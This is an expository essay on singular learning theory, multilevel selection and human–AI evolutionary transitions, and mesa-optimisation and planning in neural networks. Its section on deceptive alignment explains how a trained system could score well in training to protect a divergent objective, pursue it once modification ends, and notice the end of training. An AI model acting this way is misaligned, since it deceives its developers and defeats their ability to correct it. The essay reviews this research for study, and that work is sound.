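Frank calls the law "not an empirical hypothesis" but "simply a notational partition of change into specific parts". In its descriptive form it cannot be false, because fitness is defined as the new share divided by the old one. To predict a step, we need to know the fitnesses beforehand from another source, such as a loss function. To predict the result of a million steps, we also need to know how the slopes change along the way.

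A network trained to add numbers on a clock face with 53 hours, using 40% of the possible sums, might memorise those sums or learn a method that works for all of them. Every update fits the equation in either case, and both results can have almost no training error.

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, notes that large networks have astronomically many weight settings that fit the training examples perfectly but disagree on other inputs. Counting parameters does not explain why training so often finds a setting that works on new data, since the same networks can also fit labels that are pure noise.

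### Singular learning theory

Mathematician Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory answers the question for a Bayesian learner, which begins with some probability on every possible setting of the weights and updates all these probabilities as data arrive. In Frank's terms, this is selection on a population that contains every setting, so it matters how many settings near a given solution do almost as well.

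Levine illustrates the idea with a loss of *a*²*b*² for two weights that each range from −1 to 1. Every setting with *a* = 0 or *b* = 0 has zero loss, and the settings with a loss below 0.0001 cover about 5.6% of the square. If the loss were *a*² + *b*², only *a* = *b* = 0 would have zero loss, and those below 0.0001 would cover about 0.008%, roughly 700 times less.

The learning coefficient, λ, measures how fast this area shrinks as the required fit gets tighter. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the share of settings within ε of the best loss is proportional to ε raised to the power λ. For *a*² + *b*², λ is 1, and for *a*²*b*² it is 1/2. An ordinary statistical model with *d* parameters has λ = *d*/2, so 2λ acts as an effective number of parameters. Neural networks often have a much smaller λ because many of their weights can change without affecting the output. For example, if all the outgoing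 weights of a unit are zero, its incoming weights can take any value.

The probability that the learner finally gives to the region around a solution depends on the region's free energy, which is approximately

*nL* + λ log *n*,

where *n* is the number of training examples and *L* is the solution's average loss per example. Lower free energy means a higher probability. With *n* = 1,000,000, log *n* is about 13.8. A solution whose λ is lower by 100 therefore gains 1,380, which offsets a loss higher by about 0.0014 per example.

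The balance between loss and complexity shifts as data accumulate. Suppose one solution has a loss of 0.010 and a λ of 300, and another has a loss of 0.011 and a λ of 200. With a million examples, the learner favours the second, simpler solution. Beyond about 1.4 million, it favours the first, because the penalty for higher loss grows in proportion to *n*, while the penalty for complexity grows only with the logarithm of *n*. *Programs as Singularities* (2025) describes the same competition between candidate programs for a task. *Patterning* (2026) points out that when the losses are equal, λ determines which algorithm the learner favours. A lower λ also means better predictions. If some setting of the weights describes the data exactly, the learner's expected error on new data is about λ/*n*.

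### Tests on neural networks

The clock-arithmetic task is a popular test because of a phenomenon called grokking. A network first memorises the training sums and does badly on the others. After much more training, it abruptly starts to get the others right.

Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, interpret this as a move from a memorising solution with a higher λ to a general one with a lower λ. They derived exact formulas for λ in small networks whose hidden units square their inputs. In a typical solution, a unit with *d* incoming and *p* outgoing weights adds (*d* + *p* − 1)/2 to λ, up to a ceiling. The −1 appears because doubling the incoming weights and dividing the outgoing ones by four leaves the output unchanged. Their estimates of λ during training tracked the start of generalisation. They also distinguish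 which solution is statistically preferred from when SGD will move to it, and their formulas address only the first, since the theory concerns a growing amount of data and grokking happens while the data stay the same.

Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested whether the wait before grokking depends exponentially on the change in free energy, a hypothesis borrowed from the chemistry of reaction rates. Of 500 networks trained on sums with 53 numbers, 168 grokked. Their waiting times varied in the predicted direction, but the fit was weak. A second test, on 60 very small networks that pass through several stages, was inconclusive because the direction of the trend depended on the method used to detect the stages.

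Lakkapragada had more success checking λ itself. For a simple network whose middle layer has *r* units between 100 inputs and 100 outputs, theory gives λ = 100*r* − 0.5*r*², and the estimates followed 87.3*r* − 0.43*r*². In another trial, however, a large network that memorised a wave-like function had a lower λ than a compact model suited to the function. The two had different designs, so this does not refute the theory, but it shows that a low λ does not guarantee a general solution.

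Measurement is part of the difficulty. The usual method adds noise to the trained weights while keeping them near their starting values, and records how much the loss rises on average. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) warns that this sampling has no theoretical guarantee of converging and can take a lot of work to calibrate. Exact values are available only for a limited set of models.

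Researchers have nevertheless used the approach well beyond clock arithmetic. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) cites several studies from 2025 and 2026 to support applying it to networks trained in the ordinary way. Levine reports that related estimates have identified tens of thousands of candidate structures inside a language model with a billion parameters. Estimates of λ also jump at particular moments in training, as new internal structure forms, although most of this work concerns fairly small networks. These results suggest that λ measures a real property of a trained network, but they are weaker evidence that training produced that network because its λ was low.

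### From Bayesian learning to gradient descent

A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to every setting of the weights, whereas SGD follows one path from one starting point and so may never reach a large, accurate region. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) models this by adjusting the Bayesian probabilities for how accessible each region is to SGD. According to *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), researchers have verified the theory for Bayesian learning in small models, but its connection to the stages seen in SGD training is still a conjecture.

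There is now a plausible mechanism for the connection. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) analyses gradient descent with equal random noise in every direction. For example, the loss *x*⁴*y*² is zero whenever *x* or *y* is zero. If a network starts on the line *y* = 0, the gradient is zero, so gradient descent alone would leave it there. But noise repeatedly moves *y* slightly away from zero, and the loss then slopes down towards *x* = 0. Gradient descent therefore pushes *x* towards zero, more strongly as it gets closer. The network eventually reaches the line *x* = 0 and stays there. That line has a λ of 1/4, compared with 1/2 for the line where it started.

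Larsson has not proved that the full process converges to this behaviour, and the analysis holds the data fixed, whereas Watanabe's theory describes what happens as data accumulate. The analysis also requires the noise to be the same in every direction, which the noise from batches of data generally is not. This difference in noise could affect which solution training reaches, even though it may look minor when we compare SGD with mutation. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists the role of this noise among its open questions, along with whether λ, measured during training, could predict abrupt changes in a model's abilities or honesty.

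Levine proposes starting with deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several matrices in a row and are simple enough to solve exactly. Such a network learns the strongest patterns in the data first. If it starts from small weights and the patterns differ enough in strength, its error falls in steps with long plateaus between them. The conjecture is that some version of λ rises at each step, as the network takes on more structure. Proving this first requires a new definition of λ, because the usual one applies at a minimum of the loss, and the plateaus lie near points where the loss still falls in some directions.

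A proof that SGD favours low λ would not show that it favours the behaviour developers want. Levine stresses that the theory does not rule out a shortcut that works on the training data and fails elsewhere. Suppose a shortcut and the intended solution fit a million examples equally well, but the shortcut's λ is lower by 10. A Bayesian learner would then favour the shortcut by a factor of roughly 10⁶⁰.

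## What happens when selection acts on parts and wholes at once?

A trait can become rarer in every group of a population while becoming more common in the population as a whole. This happens when selection within groups opposes selection between them. Biologists call the combination multilevel selection and can measure its two parts with the Price equation.

### A worked example

Suppose a population has two groups of 100 animals. Cooperators, which might warn their neighbours of predators, make up 80% of group A and 20% of group B, and the rest are defectors. Each animal leaves 1 offspring plus twice the share of cooperators in its group, but a cooperator leaves 0.2 fewer because giving warnings is risky. Offspring behave like their parents and stay in the same group.

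| | Group A | Group B | Whole population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators before | 80 of 100 (80%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Offspring per cooperator | 2.4 | 1.2 | 2.16 |
| Offspring per defector | 2.6 | 1.4 | 1.64 |
| Cooperators after | 192 of 244 (78.7%) | 24 of 136 (17.6%) | 216 of 380 (56.8%) |

Defectors do better than cooperators in both groups. But group A grows much faster than group B, and most cooperators live in A, so their overall share rises by 0.068.

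Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, explains how to separate the two effects by treating each group as a variant and its share of cooperators as the trait. The covariance term then measures selection between groups. Group A's relative fitness is 2.44/1.9, or 1.284, and group B's is 0.716, so each is 0.284 from the average. Their shares of cooperators are each 0.3 from the average, so the covariance is 0.284 × 0.3 = 0.085. The other term usually covers changes between parent and offspring. Here it covers the fall in each group's share of cooperators, an average change of −0.017 when weighted by fitness. Selection among the members causes that fall, so we could apply the equation again inside each group, and again inside each animal if its cells competed.

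These figures hold for one generation. If the groups never mix, cooperators reach about 70% of the population in the fifth generation and then decline, because by then nearly every animal belongs to group A, where defectors are still gaining. Cooperation lasts only if something keeps producing groups with different proportions of cooperators.

### What the split means

The 0.085 may not be the amount of change that group selection caused, for reasons the philosopher Samir Okasha discusses in *Evolution and the Levels of Selection* (2006). Suppose the same two groups contain 80% and 20% fast runners, and that a fast runner leaves 1.5 offspring and a slow one 1, whatever group they live in. Group A grows faster only because it has more fast runners, but in the Price equation 0.036 of the total rise of 0.10 still counts as selection between groups. Okasha calls such effects cross-level by-products.

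Contextual analysis is meant to remove them. It uses multiple regression to estimate how an animal's fitness depends on its own trait, with the make-up of its group held fixed, and on the make-up of its group, with its own trait held fixed. For the runners, it attributes the whole change to individuals. For the cooperators, it attributes +0.095 to the group and −0.026 to the individual. The total is the same as in the Price split, but that split had attributed part of the fitness lost by cooperating to the groups, since a group with more cooperators loses more.

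Contextual analysis also has trouble when every group produces the same number of offspring. If each group's territory can support exactly 100 offspring, for example, there seems to be no selection between groups. But a fast runner gains less when its neighbours are also fast, and contextual analysis counts this as a group effect.

Earnshaw (2015), in *Group selection and contextual analysis*, argues that the Price split suits cases where a group's fitness means the number of new groups it founds, but not cases like the cooperators, where it means the number of individual offspring. Earnshaw also concludes that in some cases there is no determinate answer to how much of the change group selection caused.

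Kin selection theory describes the cooperators without using the idea of selection between groups. Under the biologist William Hamilton's rule, cooperation spreads when *rb* > *c*, where *c* is the fitness a cooperator loses, *b* is the fitness its neighbours gain and *r* is their relatedness. The average cooperator in the example lives in a group with 68% cooperators and the average defector in one with 32%, so *r* is 0.36. Since *b* is 2 and *c* is 0.2, cooperation spreads. Multiplying *rb* − *c* by the variance of the trait, 0.25, and dividing by the mean fitness of 1.9 gives 0.068 again.

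Biologists who call kin selection and group selection equivalent mean that the two methods give the same result. This depends on defining relatedness broadly, as a statistical association between social partners, who need not be family. Critics doubt that formulas such as the Price equation explain much. Frank recounts that Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues compared the equation to the footballer Johan Cruyff's remark that the secret of success is to score one more goal than your opponent. Frank defends the equation as a way to find out which details don't affect the outcome.

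A more practical way to look for causes is to ask what would happen if someone reshuffled the animals so that half of each group had the trait. Fast runners would still rise from 50% to 60%. Cooperators would fall from 50% to 47.4%, so their success depends on how the population is grouped.

### How parts become an individual

During a major transition in individuality, things that once reproduced separately become parts of something that reproduces as a whole. Genes joined into chromosomes, single cells gave rise to animals and plants, and some solitary insects evolved to live in colonies. Two microbes, an archaeon and a bacterium, formed the ancestor of all complex cells. The bacterium's descendants are the mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy and have lost most of their own genes.

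Biologists distinguish fraternal transitions, in which relatives stay together, from egalitarian ones, in which unrelated partners join. In either kind, the whole can evolve as a unit only if its parts gain little by competing with each other. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* (Nejad Kourki, 2025) lists bottlenecks, policing and a reproductive division of labour as typical ways of aligning the parts' interests.

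A bottleneck is a stage at which the whole passes through one or a few cells. Most animals begin as a single fertilised egg, so their cells are almost genetically identical. If we change the example so that a single animal founds each group and half the founders are cooperators, every group consists entirely of cooperators, which have 2.8 offspring each, or entirely of defectors, which have 1 each. Selection has no variation to act on within the groups, and cooperators rise from 50% to 73.7% in one generation.

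Policing removes the reward for competing. Honeybee workers can lay eggs that develop into males, but other workers eat most of them. If the groups in the original example made every defector also lose 0.2 offspring, and enforcement itself didn't reduce anyone's offspring, the share of cooperators would stay constant within each group and rise to 60% overall. Under a reproductive division of labour, most parts have few or no offspring of their own, so a skin cell or a worker bee spreads its genes mainly by helping the germ cells or the queen.

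Unrelated partners need some way to succeed or fail together. For example, genes on one chromosome replicate together, and mitochondria usually come from only one parent, which prevents two lineages from competing inside the offspring.

All these mechanisms look like products of selection on wholes, which raises the question of how such selection started. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey (2023) proposes that the surroundings can supply the conditions for selection that wholes at first lack. Rainey calls this ecological scaffolding. For example, microbes might form mats around reeds in a pond, with the gaps between the reeds keeping the mats separate. When a mat sinks, cells from another mat colonise the empty reed, and the new mat resembles the one they came from. The mats now vary, reproduce and inherit traits, although no cell has evolved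 an ability to make this happen.

Rainey also reports a laboratory version by Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell, who used two strains of bacteria that differed only in glowing red or green. They filled 60 wells with equal mixtures, which look yellow. Every 48 hours they chose 30 wells and started two new ones from each, each with about 100 cells. After 35 rounds of choosing at random, the faster-growing green strain had taken over every well, but both strains survived when they chose the yellowest wells. Selection on communities can therefore overcome selection on cells, at least while an experimenter does the choosing. Rainey expects the strains to eventually evolve interactions that keep the mixture stable without help, but the support for this comes from mathematical models.

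### When suppression fails

Cancer is selection among the cells of a body. A mutant cell that keeps dividing despite signals to stop leaves more descendants than its neighbours, even though it harms the body they all depend on. Most cancers die with their host, so the process has to start again in each new body.

A few cancers have escaped this limit. Tumour cells pass between dogs during mating, between Tasmanian devils, and between some clams and mussels. Each of these cancers began in the cells of one animal and now evolves as a separate lineage, somewhat like a parasite. The dog tumour has survived for thousands of years.

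Selfish genetic elements escape more easily because eggs and sperm carry them into the next generation. A male house mouse with one copy of a stretch of DNA called the *t* haplotype often passes it to more than 90% of its offspring, instead of the usual half. Males with two copies die as embryos or are sterile. Selection within animals therefore favours the haplotype while selection between animals works against it, as with the defectors in the two groups.

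Cheating does not always harm the whole in the long run. In experiments with bacteria, mutants that exploited simple groups of cells sometimes also founded new groups, a role similar to that of eggs and sperm.

### Could humans and AI form one individual?

In 2025 the evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg asked whether humans and AI might undergo a transition of this kind. Bownds (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, reprints the opening of their essay, which describes a hypothetical AI system that is spread throughout society, persists without replicating, and both learns from people and shapes them. Humans might handle reproduction and supply energy while AI coordinated information, a little like the mitochondria and nucleus of a cell.

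The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) describes as speculative the idea that humans and AI could become a single evolutionary individual. As signs of this, it notes that AI already influences people's choice of partner, careers and access to education, that people train AI which then changes how they behave, and that they increasingly rely on it for memory and decisions. This influence and dependence are not enough to support the idea, since agriculture also changed how people lived and made them dependent on crops without turning farmers and wheat into one individual. We would also need evidence that human–AI combinations reproduce, that their offspring resemble them, and that some combinations leave more offspring because of how the human and AI work together.

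Rainey's 2023 paper describes how AI could come to be inherited alongside genes. Suppose a law required everyone to have an AI device and parents to copy its contents to their children's devices. Each child would then inherit both genes and an AI adapted to the family, and selection could act on the person and the AI together. To the objection that parents also pass on hammers, Rainey replies that an AI, unlike a hammer, can learn from its owner and respond in real time, so people and AI could adapt to each other much faster.

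The argument is broader in Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*. Biologists usually explain transitions by mergers of separate lineages, but here a lineage produces a new component itself and then incorporates it into its own reproduction. Transmissible cancers show that a body can produce a new evolving lineage, though they remain harmful to their hosts and so are evidence for only half of the process. The paper considers three routes for AI:

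- **Persistent AI:** systems that do not reproduce change which people have children. This alters human evolution but creates no new individual.
- **Replicating AI:** AI lineages that evolve independently form partnerships with people, much as the two microbes did.
- **Inherited AI:** children receive AI shaped by their parents, as in the 2023 scenario. Rainey considers this the clearest candidate.

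*When does a tool become part of an individual?* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2026) states how to recognise such a transition and stresses that it does not predict one. We can use its criteria to say what would count against the inherited route. If a child's AI resembled the parents' no more than a stranger's did, there would be no inheritance. This seems likely while most people use the same few models and companies replace them every few months. Even if AIs were copied faithfully from parent to child, selection could not act on them if their differences did not affect how many children people had. Human generations last decades, so nobody yet has the data to test this.

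Companies might change faster. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* suggests that a firm could store its routines and knowledge in AI systems, copy them to a new site and recruit new staff there. Schönfeldt's short theoretical abstract, *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, develops this idea and argues that cheap copying could give such firms true parents and offspring.

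Nejad Kourki objects to earlier theories about human societies because societies mostly persist or grow, and seldom produce many daughter societies that resemble them. *Human societal development*, by Yohay Carmel, considers whether society is becoming an individual of which people are parts. People do now depend heavily on one another, but Nejad Kourki argues that this dependence does not make a society reproduce. The same objection will defeat the business route if firms that use AI mainly expand, or copy their methods from competitors as often as from a parent firm.

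A human and an AI that formed a single evolutionary individual would not necessarily think as one. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, treats these as separate questions. The further test, for cognitive integration, is whether a person and an AI jointly maintain and revise memories that guide both of them across many kinds of task. Shi lists this degree of integration as "not established".

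Hochberg calls such a transition "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", since past ones produced more complex and stable forms of life. But each time, the parts lost much of their independence. *Cognition spaces* (2026) warns that without ways to align incentives and suppress internal conflict, human–AI systems risk harmful dependence or a loss of autonomy. Even successful alignment might not protect people's interests. Rainey points out that selection on the combination would not depend on which partner came first, and that a firm that reproduced through its AI would tend to keep the employees who followed the AI's routines.

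## When does an outer process produce an optimiser with its own goal?

Training might produce an inner optimiser whose objective differs from the one used in training. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard account of how this could happen. It uses "optimiser" only for systems that search internally for whatever scores highly on an objective represented inside them.

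This definition depends on the algorithm a system runs, not on what its behaviour achieves, so a bottle cap is not an optimiser even though it keeps water in the bottle. Gradient descent is one, because it searches through settings of a network's weights. If it finds a network that also searches, the paper calls that network a mesa-optimizer. The term refers to the whole network, not to a small agent within it.

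Suppose developers train an agent to reach the door in a series of mazes, and every door happens to be red. Pursuing either "reach the door" or "reach something red" earns the same reward in these mazes. In a new maze with a blue door and some red furniture, the agent might skilfully find its way to the furniture. Hubinger and colleagues use the term "inner alignment" for the task of making the inner optimiser's objective match the training objective. Outer alignment is the task of making the training objective match what the developers want.

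### What would favour an inner optimiser

The main argument concerns diverse tasks. Suppose that training can supply *P* bits of optimisation in total, and that the network will face *N* situations, each needing a completely different policy. Training can tune a separate response for each situation, which divides the bits *N* ways, or it can build a search procedure that the network reuses in all of them. If a procedure that contributes *x* bits costs *f*(*x*) bits to build, each situation receives

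(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*.

For example, let *P* be 1,000 and suppose building *x* bits of search takes *x*² bits. With 10 situations, the best choice is *x* = 5, and stored responses supply 97.5 of the 102.5 bits each situation receives. With 60 situations, the best choice is *x* = 30, and search supplies 30 of the 31.7 bits.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model. Its most doubtful assumption is that the situations have nothing in common. A rule about knight forks helps a chess player in thousands of positions, and the more such rules a task allows, the weaker the argument for search becomes.

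A second pressure comes from limits on what a network can store. A general method for finding paths takes less space than a list of every turn through a large maze. Training that strongly favours compact policies could produce a path-finder even if it used only one maze. Noughts and crosses creates no such pressure because a few simple rules are enough for perfect play.

Memory should help too, since it lets a network build on intermediate results. Tasks that involve predicting people might also help, because people plan, and a network that can model their planning could reuse the same machinery for its own. This applies to language models, which learn from text that people wrote. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a teaching text, makes the general point that predicting the next word could produce an inner optimiser, just as reinforcement learning could.

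### How its objective can differ

Training adjusts a network according to its outputs, so a network can do well in training with any objective that leads to the right outputs. Hubinger and colleagues use a cleaning robot to illustrate several such objectives.

| What the robot pursues | Why it cleans during training | What it does later |
|---|---|---|
| Sweeping dusty floors as often as possible | Sweeping cleans the floor | Scatters the dust so that it can sweep again |
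| Dust in its vacuum cleaner | The floor is the easiest source of dust | Vacuums the soil from a potted plant |
| Less matter in the universe | It wrongly believes that cleaning destroys dirt | Learns the truth and stops cleaning |

The first two robots pursue proxies. The third has an objective unrelated to cleaning and cleans well only because of a mistake, so improving its knowledge makes it worse at cleaning. A robot might also have roughly the right objective but represent it imprecisely.

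"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives two reasons to expect a trained optimiser to pursue a proxy for the intended objective. First, a limited set of training tasks usually fits many objectives, and few of them match the intended one. Second, a proxy can take less computation to pursue. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later, whereas disliking pain is much quicker. This advantage grows with the complexity of the environment, but so does the number of ways the proxy can diverge from the original objective.

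### The argument for deceptive alignment

More training on more varied tasks should expose a bad proxy, and each exposure gives gradient descent a chance to correct it. Hubinger and colleagues describe a way in which this could fail. Suppose an inner optimiser meets three conditions:

- It cares about what happens after the next weight update, and not just about the current task.
- It knows that training is selecting it for some objective, and has a fair idea of what that objective is.
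- It expects the threat of modification to end at some point.

Such a system has a reason to score well in training whatever its own objective is, because a low score would lead to changes in its weights, and it might then no longer pursue that objective. Once it reliably scores well, training changes it little, so its objective stays roughly the same. When the system believes that training can no longer change it, it can pursue that objective instead of a high score. Later writers call such a system a schemer.

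The paper's example is an agent that makes five trips on a small grid. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its own goal is to reach corner B. Its developers can change it after either of the first two trips, but not later. If it goes to B on the first trip, they change its goal to A, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A on the first two trips, it can go to B on the remaining three.

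If an agent couldn't tell one trip from another, its best policy under the stated rules would be to go to B with probability 5/9 each time (the paper gives 0.61), which yields an average of 1.13 visits. This is barely better than the single visit it gets by always going to B, so hiding the end of training would remove most of the gain from deception. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that developers could hide it completely. A system might notice that it has left a simulation, that it has been running for longer than usual, or that it now has more memories.

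The conditions for deception are demanding. The paper says it is unclear when training would produce an objective that extends beyond the current task, and suggests that this is most likely where good performance requires planning across episodes. Deception also requires extra computation, because the system must keep looking for a chance to pursue its own objective while doing its work. The outcome depends on whether gradient descent corrects the objective before the system understands its situation. If it does, the argument does not apply. If understanding comes first, the system can protect whatever objective it has then, which is probably a proxy, since most objectives that fit the training data are. The paper describes its analysis as speculative, and the argument gives no basis for judging how probable either order is.

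### Objections to the account

One objection is that the definition leaves out controllers, in Demski's sense, that steer without searching. A controller far more capable than a thermostat could be dangerous without comparing plans. The agent in the maze, for example, might have learned to turn towards anything red. It would fail in the same way as a searching agent, but a test for internal search would miss it.

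Hubinger and colleagues concede much of this in a footnote, writing that their real worry is optimisation towards a coherent but unsafe objective, and that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for it. Search is still a reason to expect competence in unfamiliar situations. An agent that turns towards red gets stuck behind a wall that its rules don't cover, while one that plans a route can go round it.

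Another objection is that gradient descent may favour stored responses over search. Developers usually spend far more computation on training a network than on any single answer, so it is more efficient to work out good responses in advance and let the network recall them. Gradient descent also needs each small change to bring some improvement, which a heuristic can do at once but half of a search algorithm may not. The paper makes both points itself and adds that a penalty on running time would discourage search. However, the parts of a search algorithm might be useful separately. For example, a chess network that represents where a bishop could move already evaluates positions better, and it could later use the same representation to look ahead.

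It is also unclear what counts as search. A network might consider two continuations or two thousand, and might judge them by calculating their results or by using a learned estimate of what usually works. The 2019 paper acknowledges that no general and precise definition of an optimiser exists. Researchers have made progress by asking narrower questions that experiments can answer: whether a network represents its own future actions, whether those representations affect what it does now, and whether it compares alternatives by their consequences.

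### Planning in game-playing networks

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program. They removed its hand-written search and kept only the network that proposes moves, so any planning had to happen inside a single pass through the network. From 900,000 puzzles they selected about 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker one didn't.

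Their main method was activation patching. They ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered version of it, then copied the internal activity for one square of the altered board into the original run. If the answer changed, that square had held information the network needed. The revealing square was the destination of the player's second move, after the opponent's reply. Patching it in a middle layer lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential square in each puzzle among those with no obvious role lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

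The researchers also found a component that carries information from the square of the later move to the square of the first. Blocking this connection, out of about 1.5 million of its kind, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A simple probe predicted the later move from the network's activity with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

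This is good evidence of look-ahead, at least in positions chosen because they seemed to need it. Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play and did not test whether the network compares several, as a search would have to. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) extends their analysis to longer lines and alternative moves.

Stronger evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes cannot be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined an agent that learned the game by trial and error, with no built-in planning procedure or model of the rules. They trained probes to predict, from the network's activity for each square, whether the agent would later step there or push a box from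 there, and in which direction. Together, these predictions formed a map of the agent's intended route. The map grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and it sometimes changed when a route turned out to be blocked.

To test whether the agent used this map, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. They edited the agent's activity so that the map showed the short route as unused and the long route as begun. The agent took the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer, when they edited its own path, and in 56% to 81% when they edited the path of a box. Edits of similar size in random directions succeeded in about 30% of cases for the agent's path and 4% to 32% for the box's.

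The agent's plans also improved when it had to wait five steps before moving, a delay that would do little to improve a collection of fixed reflexes. Its ability to benefit from the extra time appeared during training together with the map.

Editing a network with a probe is an important test because a probe can find information that the network never uses. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that most of its probes predicted well but had little effect on behaviour when used for editing. Only the probe for the direction of the boxes had a strong effect.

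Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in a similar network. They identified 59 channels, each a grid of numbers covering the board, that store the planned paths. Erasing what these channels carried over from one step to the next cut the solve rate by 57.6%. Erasing a random 37 of them cut it by 41.3%, while erasing 37 channels with other functions cut it by only 10.5%.

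They also found the weights that extend a path one square at a time. When a path hits a wall, negative values spread back along it and remove it. When two paths compete, the one with the stronger activity suppresses the other. The network had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, but the researchers used this understanding to get it to solve a 40 by 40 level by multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4.

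Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that inner optimisers which act as agents now exist. They argue that the activity in the path channels works as a learned measure of value that differs from the training reward. The reward fell by 0.1 with each step, but the values in the channels do not depend on a path's length. The network usually chooses the shorter path only because that path is the first to connect a box with a target. The researchers could exploit this to make the network take the longer path.

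Of these studies, this one comes closest to showing an objective as well as planning. The network builds candidate paths, discards bad ones and picks a winner, so it seems fair to call the process a search. The objective is harder to isolate. The targets are part of the picture the network receives, and its preference for short paths comes from the timing of the process and is not represented anywhere as a goal. The experiments did not test whether the network would keep pushing boxes onto targets if the meaning of the symbols changed or if training continued with a different reward. There is also no sign that the network has an objective extending beyond the current level, and the argument for deceptive alignment requires one.

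### Planning in language models

A language model produces one token at a time, so researchers who study planning look for cases where an earlier token depends on a later one. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) counts a model as planning if an internal feature encodes a future token and influences the tokens before it.

Rhyming couplets are a convenient test. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which Anthropic researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a first line ending in "grab it". The model completed the couplet with a line about a starving rabbit, and a feature for "rabbit" was already active before that line began. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the line more often ended in "habit", and the words leading up to it also changed. The evidence was a few striking examples from one closed model.

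Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, also looked for planning in Qwen-3, a family of open models. They began with a very short plan, choosing "a" or "an" to fit the word that will follow. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an", but only because the next word will be "accountant". The smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always chose "a". The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. Switching off the features for the coming noun made the models worse at these cases, and amplifying those features fivefold corrected many of the smaller models' mistakes.

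Planning a whole line of verse was much rarer. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the features for one rhyme with those for another, the larger models ended the line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for rhymes without interference. But the words before the new rhyme led up to it no better than the original words had. The models mostly began the second line without a plan and looked back for the rhyme near the end.

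Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion from 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. When they changed the activity at a single token near the end of a couplet's first line, both the rhyme in the second line and the words before it changed. One couplet had ended with joy that "will sing", but when steered towards "-ight", the model wrote of something bathed in golden light. They also removed the first line and the final word, and asked the model to complete what was left. It supplied the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the remaining words must have been leading towards it.

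The two groups agree that larger models plan more strongly, but disagree about how small a model can plan, perhaps partly because their tests differed. Maar and colleagues hid the first line, so only the middle of the second line could suggest the rhyme. In Hanna and Ameisen's main comparison, the model could still see the first line and was still being pushed towards the new rhyme, which could mask a small contribution from the words in between.

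Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, asked where models store the rhyme. In the largest models of three families, with up to 70 billion parameters, a probe could read the rhyme at the line break, before the second line began. They then replaced the activity at that point with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. Only Gemma-3-27B followed the new rhyme, in up to 63% of samples. The change had no effect on the other models, which continued to rely on the last word of the first line. The estimate is rough because it rests on five pairs of prompts, but the result again shows that a plan a probe can read may have no effect on what the model writes.

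These results are relevant to the objection that gradient descent favours stored responses. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan only after exhausting simpler ways to reduce their loss. In ordinary pretraining, a model always continues from the correct text, so it doesn't face the results of poor planning. During reinforcement learning it continues from its own output, which may put more pressure on it to plan. The models in these experiments are far smaller than the strongest ones now in use, so if planning keeps growing with scale, the experiments understate how well the strongest models can plan.

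None of the language-model studies shows a stable objective. The rhyme comes from the prompt and stops mattering at the end of the couplet. Hanna and Ameisen also found that models use different mechanisms for different tasks, which looks more like a set of separate skills than one general planner with one goal.

### The human case

Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, yet many people use contraception. In a 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares treat this as a warning about AI. People who desired sex tended to have children, so the desire spread, even though it was not a desire for descendants. Once people could have sex without having children, many did. Likewise, a company might train an AI to be helpful and get one pursuing a different goal that had accompanied helpfulness during training. The difference might not show until the AI had options it lacked before.

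Hubinger and colleagues make the same comparison, with evolution as the outer process and the human brain as the inner optimiser. They call it "an evocative analogy" and do not expect it to survive close scrutiny.

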